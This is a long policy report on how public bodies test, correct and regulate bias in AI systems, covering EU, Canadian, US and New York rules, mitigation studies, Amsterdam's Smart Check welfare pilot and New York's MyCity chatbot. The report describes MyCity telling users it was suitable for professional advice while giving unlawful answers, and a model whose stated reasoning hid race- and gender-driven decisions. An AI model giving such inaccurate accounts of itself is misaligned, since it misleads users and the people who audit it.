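The convention's assessment method, HUDERIA, is voluntary. An organisation first examines the system's context and decides whether a full assessment is needed. It consults the people likely to be affected, then rates each possible harm by how severe, reversible and likely it is and how many people it would affect. Finally, it plans how to reduce the harm and repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change. The method can help the benefits office decide which harms to test for, but not how many test cases it needs.

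None of these rules sets a minimum number of test cases, so an office could run too few to detect a serious gap and still record that it had tested for bias.

### What must happen after deployment

All the binding rules require some attention after launch, but they are less clear about what should trigger a new test. Canada's 2023 text requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, and to update the impact assessment both on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. A department that replaces one language model with another for the same task could argue that neither has changed, which would leave only the scheduled checks.

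M-25-21 addresses this problem more directly. Agencies must design their monitoring to detect changes to an AI system, its data or its context, and plan to reassess the system after any "significant modification", meaning an update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But an agency may not know whether the old results are misleading until it has tested again, so it is safer to treat every model replacement as significant. The memorandum also requires testing and periodic human review only "where feasible", which lets agencies do less.

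Under the AI Act, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this by 2 September 2027. The public body must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and update its rights assessment when the facts in it change. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so they may include unlawful discrimination.

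A public body must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many comparisons between groups. In the earlier example, the benefits office needed about 10 months of applications to detect a 5-point gap for a group that made up 5% of applicants. Where data protection law allows, the office should keep the records it needs for monitoring for longer than six months.

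The Commission's proposal to let deployers use sensitive data to check for bias became law in the 2026 amendments, as Article 4a of the Act. The benefits office can now use data on ethnic origin or disability for this purpose where strictly necessary, under the same safeguards as a provider. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias.

Generative AI systems may also lose the extra time until 2030 early, because a significant design change after December 2027 brings the full rules into effect at once. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change, but it easily could, since a new model can alter every output. Providers often retire models within a couple of years, so few generative systems could keep the same model until 2030. Equality law already applies to these systems, whichever date the full rules take effect.

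### Who checks the work

Canada is the only one of the four jurisdictions whose AI rules routinely require outside experts to review a public body's system before launch. Under the 2023 text, a department needs at least one qualified expert at the second and third impact levels and at least two at the highest. The experts can come from universities, other government bodies, research organisations or specialist companies. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

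The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has set out how to conduct these reviews since January 2025. A published review lets outsiders judge the test, but a department that chooses and pays the reviewer can still choose a sympathetic one.

The directive also requires departments to keep every released version of proprietary software used in a decision system, and to preserve the government's right to test those versions in an audit or court case. This would solve much of the problem of version drift. But a department probably could not meet the requirement with a model that runs only on the provider's computers, since the provider does not hand over a copy.

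In the United States, the independent reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and must sign the assessment. The signature makes clear who is responsible, but it does not give the reviewer power to stop the launch.

The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need certification by an outside body. The provider of a benefits system, for example, checks its own compliance. A public body must send the results of its rights assessment to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval.

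Equality bodies provide a further check. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, they are entitled to obtain a system's documents from the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. The authority must request the documents from the provider or public body if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. A test may be more useful than another assessment because it can reveal a gap that the public body never looked for.

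In Britain, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review whether a public authority has met the equality duty, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate. A claimant can win without proving that the system discriminates, as happened in *Bridges*, but that case came three years after the police began using the software.

### "Unbiased AI" in American procurement

In American policy, "bias" can also mean ideological slant. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". As Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains, the order aims to keep out "ideological biases or social agendas", and it counts diversity, equity and inclusion among them.

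The principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025, made them contract requirements. Models must give truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

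Every new contract for a language model must include these requirements, whatever the model's intended use. At a minimum, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation on the model, user guides and a way to report problems. They can also ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The memorandum gives the example of a test that compares answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

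In a political test of this kind, an evaluator might ask a model for the best case for higher taxes and the best case for lower taxes, then compare the quality of the two answers. In a discrimination test, the evaluator keeps the request the same and changes the person it concerns. Passing one test does not show that a model would pass the other. A benefits assistant could argue equally well for higher and lower taxes and still recommend refusal more often for applicants with minority names. It could also treat every applicant equally but give slanted answers about the tax system.

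Concerns about ideological bias and discrimination overlap. The order counts discrimination by race or sex as a form of ideological bias. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had warned that models built around diversity principles could cause "algorithmic discrimination", Hansen reported for MeriTalk. M-25-21 still lists output that discriminates based on a protected characteristic among the risks of AI. M-26-04 does not replace that memorandum or civil rights law.

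There is a reasonable case for the principles. A political slant in a widely used model could affect millions of answers without officials noticing. Attempts to reduce bias can also make answers less accurate. The order's example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and Wang and colleagues found that telling models to be unbiased led some to deny real differences between groups. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask developers how they have adjusted a model's answers.

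The main difficulty is deciding what counts as neutral. A government that treats diversity as an ideology may see a correction for discrimination as bias, while another may see bias in a model without one. *AI Insights*, for example, suggests instructing models to consider demographic balance and avoid assumptions based on protected characteristics. An American agency could probably do this openly, since the neutrality principle allows judgements that users can easily see. A vendor might still avoid it for fear of losing a contract. It would be better for both to correct only gaps they have measured and to check that factual answers remain accurate.

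In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim but argues that the rules are too weak to achieve it. The memorandum lets agencies rely on vendors' own tests and does not require independent ones. It also sets no minimum level of detail for the documents vendors provide, so a vendor could submit a vague description of its model's training and a good score on a benchmark it chose itself.

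Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to add the new terms only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they exercise an option to extend the contract. Hickok points out that most major providers already had contracts, including xAI, which signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency. A group of organisations, including Hickok's, had warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiratorial content and Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of the model.

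Hickok also objects that complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is only partly fair, because agencies must give their own staff a way to report violations, although members of the public are not guaranteed one. Agencies are applying the rules. Instructions issued in May by the Department of Energy (2026) describe both principles as ones that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.

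### What the compliance records contain

The fullest evidence on mandatory bias audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

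The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require audits for disability or age, and it sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another complies with the audit law if it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking other laws.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules broadly limit this to cases where the employer relies on a score, ranking or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human conclusions. A tool that writes summaries of applications would probably not need an audit.

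In an early check of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, which makes the law very hard to enforce.

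In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Staff at the city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were following the law.

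The record for US federal agencies is more recent but less detailed. After the April 2026 deadline, the news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about high-impact AI, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA had only one high-impact use, but had not completed the independent review or finished developing its monitoring. The State Department listed no information about appeals for its two remaining uses.

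Some agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying their AI systems. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since a general office assistant is not usually a principal basis for decisions about people. But it could become one if staff used it to assess applications, so a label based on the product's name is unreliable.

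Several agencies with extensive powers over people had neither published an updated list nor answered FedScoop's questions. They included the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Few agencies reported using a waiver, but the Department of Energy did, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Even a complete entry reveals little about discrimination. OMB asks agencies, mostly through multiple-choice questions, whether they tested a high-impact system before deployment and whether they have a process for monitoring it, but it does not ask how large any gap between groups is. OMB also asks which demographic variables the system explicitly uses. An agency could truthfully answer "none" for a language model that infers ethnic origin from applicants' names.

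Canada has had trouble even listing its AI systems. The government built its public AI register by combining published impact assessments with other existing sources, including answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. It calls this an early version and plans to replace it after consulting the public.

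## Can a biased system be corrected, and does the correction last?

If the benefits office's assistant fails a bias test, the office can try to correct it. The cheapest corrections change the model's input or output text, and the office can make them itself. More expensive ones change the model, which usually only the provider can do. Most corrections of both kinds have worked in at least one experiment. But an instruction that helped one model has made others much worse, and a correction that works on short test cases can fail once the prompt contains the details of a real workplace.

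### Removing names and other signals

Software can strip names, titles and pronouns from an application before the model reads it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested this in an audit of five models that sorted emergency patients by urgency. Gemini 3 Flash's answer changed in 11.7% of pairs when only the patient's gender differed. With name, age and gender removed, the rate fell to 0.5%. For GPT-4.1 Nano, it fell from 9.9% to 4.8%.

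Software that removes these signals is bound to do well on a matched-pair test, so the improvement is weak evidence of how it would treat real applicants. GPT-4.1 Nano's remaining 4.8% must come from random variation or clues left in the text.

Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by adding membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Open-weight models favoured candidates from two historically black colleges over candidates from two mostly white ones, although a college can signal prestige or region as well as race.

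Models may make more biased decisions when a text hints at a person's group than when it states the group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared the two cases. With hints, biased decisions against the person rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while biased decisions in the person's favour rose by 0.9. One possible explanation is that providers have tuned models to be careful when a group is named. But the results got worse for every racial group, including white people, so the hints may have made the task harder by making the text less clear.

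Removing information can also make answers less accurate. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy score fell from 0.598 to 0.584 and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 0.458 to 0.417, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that loss may come from removing age, which matters in an emergency.

Trying to remove every trace of group membership can reduce accuracy more. Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen built a conventional house-pricing model that weakened the link between its inputs and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. According to their *Online Appendix to Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market*, it narrowed the price gap between neighbourhoods more than GPT-4o did, but its prices fitted less well (an R² of 0.76, against 0.87). For the benefits office, hiding names is fairly safe, but hiding every sign of disability would remove any mention of the taxis to dialysis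 that entitle an applicant to more money.

### Instructions against bias

Telling a model not to discriminate takes almost no effort, and sometimes it works. Bowen, Stein and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), used real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race. Several generations of models recommended refusing black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates, and simple changes to the prompt reduced the gaps. In *EQUITRIAGE*, a fairness instruction cut Gemini 3 Flash's gap between women and men from 2.1 points to 0.6 with no loss of accuracy.

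The same fairness instruction backfired on two other models. The share of pairs in which changing only the patient's gender changed the answer rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. The average gap between women and men didn't necessarily widen, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three instructions on a Qwen model and a GPT model: not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, and to estimate what the answer would have been without knowing them. All three left both models biased in favour of black people. Qwen's bias in favour of women grew slightly when the researchers told it to ignore gender or to imagine not knowing it. The instruction to ignore race and gender also made both models answer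 yes more often overall. Removing a person's name and asking again is a more reliable way for an office to find out what its assistant would recommend without seeing the name.

How forcefully the instruction is worded matters too. In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025) had GPT-4o recommend hourly rates for freelancers based in the Philippines. When they changed only the location to the United States, the average rate rose 106.6%, from $19.07 to $39.40. A polite request not to use location reduced the gap to 54.13%, and a long, emphatic one reduced it to 24.73%. The researchers added these requests to a prompt that already told the model to take location into account, and this contradiction may explain why some of the gap remained. Gaps by age persisted even under strong instructions.

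GPT-4o showed no gender gap in this task until the researchers emphatically told it to charge more for one gender. It then gave women a premium of 22.2% or men a premium of 19.8%, depending on which gender the instruction named. The office should therefore control who can edit the assistant's instructions, because one sentence in them can create discrimination as easily as reduce it.

### Why an instruction can fail in a real workplace

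Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions worked in simple hiring prompts but failed once the prompts included details such as a real company's description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompts included details about Meta.

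The gaps depended on hard-to-predict combinations of details. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, although they had seemed a likely cause.

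Reading the models' reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. *AI Insights* recommends asking a model to explain itself so that staff can spot stereotyped thinking, but this check would have missed the bias in these 63 cases.

These studies all used models older than the leading ones of late 2026. They give the office good reason to try an instruction, but the office can't assume from them that it has worked.

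### Worked examples and output filters

The office can also put a few solved cases in the prompt. *AI Insights* describes this as showing the model which patterns to avoid and what to produce instead. But poorly chosen examples can add a bias or repeat an existing one. If every disabled applicant in them is approved, the model may treat disability as a reason to approve. If every applicant with no rent receipts is refused, the examples repeat the rule that disadvantages refugees. The office could include pairs of similar cases with different names and the same result, and then test whether these pairs help.

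An output filter checks the model's text and can block a summary that contains stereotyped language or send it to a member of staff. *AI Insights* rates filters as cheap and moderately effective, with a medium risk of making the system less useful. For a benefits office, blocking is riskier than sending the summary to staff because it could remove an applicant's account of abuse.

A filter for wording can't detect whether a recommendation would change under another name. To check this, the office could run each application twice, once with the name and once without, and withhold the recommendation if the results differ. In the earlier example, names changed the recommendation in 11% of pairs, so a similar share of applications might go to caseworkers without a recommendation. Running each application twice doubles the cost of using the model, and the check works only for signals that the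 software can remove.

### Further training

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) point out that many methods for reducing bias need access to these weights and a lot of computing power. The provider has both. A deployer can further train an open-weight model, and some providers let customers fine-tune their commercial models.

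Developers can try to correct a biased model by training it on more examples from groups underrepresented in the original data. *AI Insights* reports that as few as 30,000 examples can significantly reduce bias scores. Developers can also tune the model on ratings of its answers by people or a classifier. The guidance describes both methods as highly effective, but bias scores measure associations between words, and good scores on short tests have poorly predicted how models perform in real tasks.

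Training can also overcorrect. *Addressing 6 challenges in generative AI for digital health*, a review of research up to 2024, warns that correcting one bias can introduce another and gives Google's Gemini image generator as an example. In hiring audits of text models, an early preference for white-sounding names gave way to a smaller preference for black-sounding ones. Amsterdam also found new bias after it reweighted the training data for a predictive welfare model. A developer who measures only the bias that the training was meant to correct won't notice a new one elsewhere.

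### Changing the model's internal representations

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute what to write next. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that text about women lies further along it than text about men. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove information about the applicant's race and gender from the model's activations.

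They first ran short invented scenarios through the model and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other, with some rescaling, gave the direction *u*. They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. For any new activation *v*, the correction for one characteristic is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*,

where *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 4 for women and 2 for men, so the midpoint is 3. An application at 3.7 moves to 3, and so does one at 2.2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The software repeats this at every layer of the model and for every piece of text it reads.

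In four open-weight models, this correction reduced racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using different signals. This is much better evidence than success on the scenarios used to design the correction.

The correction reduced scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. A cruder version of the correction, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

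Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan whose method roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly on prompts in a different format. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) looked for the internal connections behind a tendency to write more positively about "us" than about "them". Altering those connections reduced the bias but substantially damaged the models' general language ability. The relevant connections also changed after further training. The study used GPT-2 and two Llama models, all old and fairly small, so the damage might differ in current models.

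The benefits office could make this correction only to an open-weight model that it runs itself. With a commercial model, it would depend on the provider. Karvonen and Marks tested only black and white candidates, and only men and women. Applying the method to disability would be risky, since the assistant has to recognise a disability to assess its costs.

### Human review

Many rules rely on a person to catch whatever the other corrections miss. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this with 528 people recruited online (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Each participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard answers from people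 who weren't paying attention.

Participants did the task once without AI and three times with recommendations that they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had set these to be balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the average preferences of three real models. After exclusions, the study had 1,526 decisions. These are the results for high-status jobs:

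| Recommendations | White share of recommended candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, people reproduced the system's preferences almost exactly. Under severe bias, they resisted a little, by about 10 points for high-status jobs and 14 or 15 for low-status ones. Wilson told HR Dive and other reporters that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. Most accepted it even then. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still swayed by them.

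Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues report that this increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. This is weak support for bias training because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect was also on choices in general, so it does not show that the test made people better at resisting a biased system.

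The participants were not professional recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the recommendations, since the candidates were equally good. A caseworker with the original application and more time might do better. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings are mixed on whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias, and they cite research in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. Caseworkers will probably notice a wrong rent in a summary because the file contradicts it, but nothing in the file will alert them when an application is borderline and either answer looks reasonable.

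Caseworkers could record their own view before they see the recommendation, but a small experiment in the housing appendix suggests that this safeguard won't be enough. In the experiment, 120 people each priced five homes, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their prices. Those who had started below the estimate raised their average price from about $397,000 to $703,000. Many had never sold a home, so deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Recording the first view would at least let the office measure how much the assistant changes decisions for each group.

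Reviewers who catch many errors may still leave groups unequally treated. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 5% of eligible majority applicants and 10% of eligible minority applicants, and caseworkers correct 40% of these errors in both groups. The wrongful refusal rates fall to 3% and 6%, so eligible minority applicants are still twice as likely to lose a payment. To bring both rates to 3%, caseworkers would have to correct 70% of the errors affecting minority applicants. They are unlikely to do that unless they know where the assistant tends to make mistakes.

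### Testing the correction

The office needs to test the correction on cases that nobody used to design it. Suppose it tests ten instructions, each on a different set of 1,000 pairs, and none has any effect. The true gap stays at 3 points, and each measured gap has a standard error of 1.04 points. By chance alone, the smallest of the ten measured gaps will average about 1.4 points. If the office tests the instruction with the smallest gap again on new pairs, the measured gap will probably return to about 3 points.

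The new test should cover every group that the assistant could affect, and combinations of groups where possible. The University of Washington (2024) reported that when researchers told ChatGPT not to discriminate against disabled people in ranking résumés, the bias fell for all but one of the disabilities they tested. An average across disabilities could have hidden the exception. The office should also check that the assistant still answers correctly when group membership matters, and that the gap hasn't closed because the assistant now refuses more of the majority.

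As in the first test, testers have to use the whole assistant, including its real instructions and documents. If caseworkers are part of the correction, the test has to include the decisions they make with and without the recommendations.

The office then has to repeat the test once the corrected assistant is in use, and again whenever the provider changes or replaces the model. It should test a new model with and without the correction, because the instruction that helped Gemini 3 Flash would have made GPT-4.1 Nano worse. An internal correction needs more work, because the directions found in one model's activations don't apply to another's. If no correction passes the test, the office has to decide whether it can keep using the recommendations.

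## What have public bodies done when a system discriminated?

New York City kept a chatbot online for 22 months after journalists reported that it was telling landlords they could refuse tenants when the law did not allow it. Amsterdam ended a welfare project in 2023 because it could not show that Smart Check, a model for selecting applicants, treated them fairly. Smart Check was predictive, not generative, and gave each applicant a risk score. But its record is unusually detailed because the city tested it before and during live use and let outsiders check the results.

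### What Smart Check was meant to do

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of the figures.

The Dutch child care benefits scandal became public in 2019. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check that same year and wanted to show that a city could do better.

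Amsterdam's caseworkers pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the initial selection so that the city would investigate fewer people and be right more often. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those with a score above 0.56. The city had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age.

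The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city removed some variables, including age, in response to the council's advice, but continued the project.

### The bias found before the pilot

To test the model, the city had to choose which errors to compare. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original version:

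| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

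That choice is easy to explain to the public, but it can leave blameless people at unequal risk. Judging by the figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The figures for who needed an investigation came from staff judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

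The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

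The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which public bodies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Staff corrected the model by changing how much weight past cases had in training, depending on the person's nationality. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But the correction dealt only with nationality. Full-time parents had already faced more wrongful flags than other applicants, and that gap widened. The city had not checked for it, and Lighthouse Reports later discovered it.

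Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials about this kind of problem before the pilot. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### A different bias in live use

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in a pilot of a few months, and this time its flags affected how applications were handled. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official entry describing the system, an employee first checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating. A colleague then investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

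The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also selected more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying who should be investigated.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold would not explain why the errors now fell on different groups.

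Chance may partly explain the result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 6.6 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured gap. The staff who decided whether a flag was wrong could also have affected the result, since the reversed pattern matches the one the city had found in its caseworkers' own selections.

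Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a milder account of the pilot. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. The first point is compatible with Lighthouse Reports' figures, given the small numbers. The second is harder to accept because the model replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison.

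Lighthouse Reports' evidence also has a weakness. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for eight groupings. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the reason was that the city could not be certain it was preventing unintended discrimination. Groot Wassink later told councillors that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024.

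Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the same rate of applications, another year would have roughly halved the margin of error. The model would also have assessed thousands more people while possibly discriminating against them, with little sign that it did the job better than staff.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The total is uncertain because several existing teams shared the work.

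Amsterdam ended the pilot and returned selection to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The criticism is fair because the pilot's errors fell on the same groups, so ending it may have changed little for them. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

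The public record is also incomplete. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results. It still includes the finding from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### What MyCity told landlords

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It was a generative system, built on Microsoft's AI service and meant to draw on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business guidance.

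Five months later, two news outlets, The Markup and THE CITY, asked New York City's chatbot questions that a business owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers (government rent assistance), that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. The law in New York forbids all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

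The voucher answer is a different kind of fault from the gaps in Smart Check, which made more mistakes about some applicants than about others. MyCity could give every landlord the same wrong answer, whatever the landlord's sex or ethnic origin, and still cause discrimination, because the person harmed was a tenant who had never used it. A matched-pair test that changed the landlord's name would have shown no gap.

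To find this fault, a tester would need to ask questions with known legal answers, phrase each one in several ways from both the landlord's and the tenant's side, and have a lawyer mark the replies. A chatbot could have this fault and also treat groups of users differently, for instance if it explained the voucher rule correctly in English but not in Spanish. The journalists were checking MyCity's answers against the law, so their findings don't show whether it also treated groups of users differently.

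The legal position also differs, because a landlord who follows the advice and rejects a voucher holder breaks the law, and the tenant's obvious claim is against the landlord. The city's responsibility is less clear, but human rights treaties require states to prevent discrimination by private parties, and an official website that permits such discrimination does the opposite.

### Why the chatbot stayed online

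Mayor Eric Adams confirmed on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot would remain available while staff fixed it. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, which had also made mistakes before improving. Weeks earlier, the city's commissioner for small businesses had told a panel that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

The city replaced the page's warning about "incorrect, harmful or biased content" with one that described a "beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The new warning also told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes.

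Later tests gave mixed results. ThePrint reported that two days after Adams spoke, the chatbot was still wrong about cash and the minimum wage. On 11 April, Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* found that the chatbot no longer gave the unlawful answer on vouchers and instead said it did not know. It also failed to answer all 13 questions that the property site had received from renters, and answered only two of ten general questions about landlords' duties correctly. Declining to answer is safer than telling landlords they can discriminate, but a landlord who asks about vouchers still doesn't learn that the law requires him to accept them.

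At a September hearing, city councillors asked for evidence that the MyCity chatbot had improved. Councillor Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had received inaccurate information about permits as recently as the week before (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). Technology chief Matthew Fraser answered that the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 over the summer. He said staff had also checked every instance of someone asking one of the questions in the press reports, and had found very few further errors. That search could not find wrong answers to questions the journalists had not asked.

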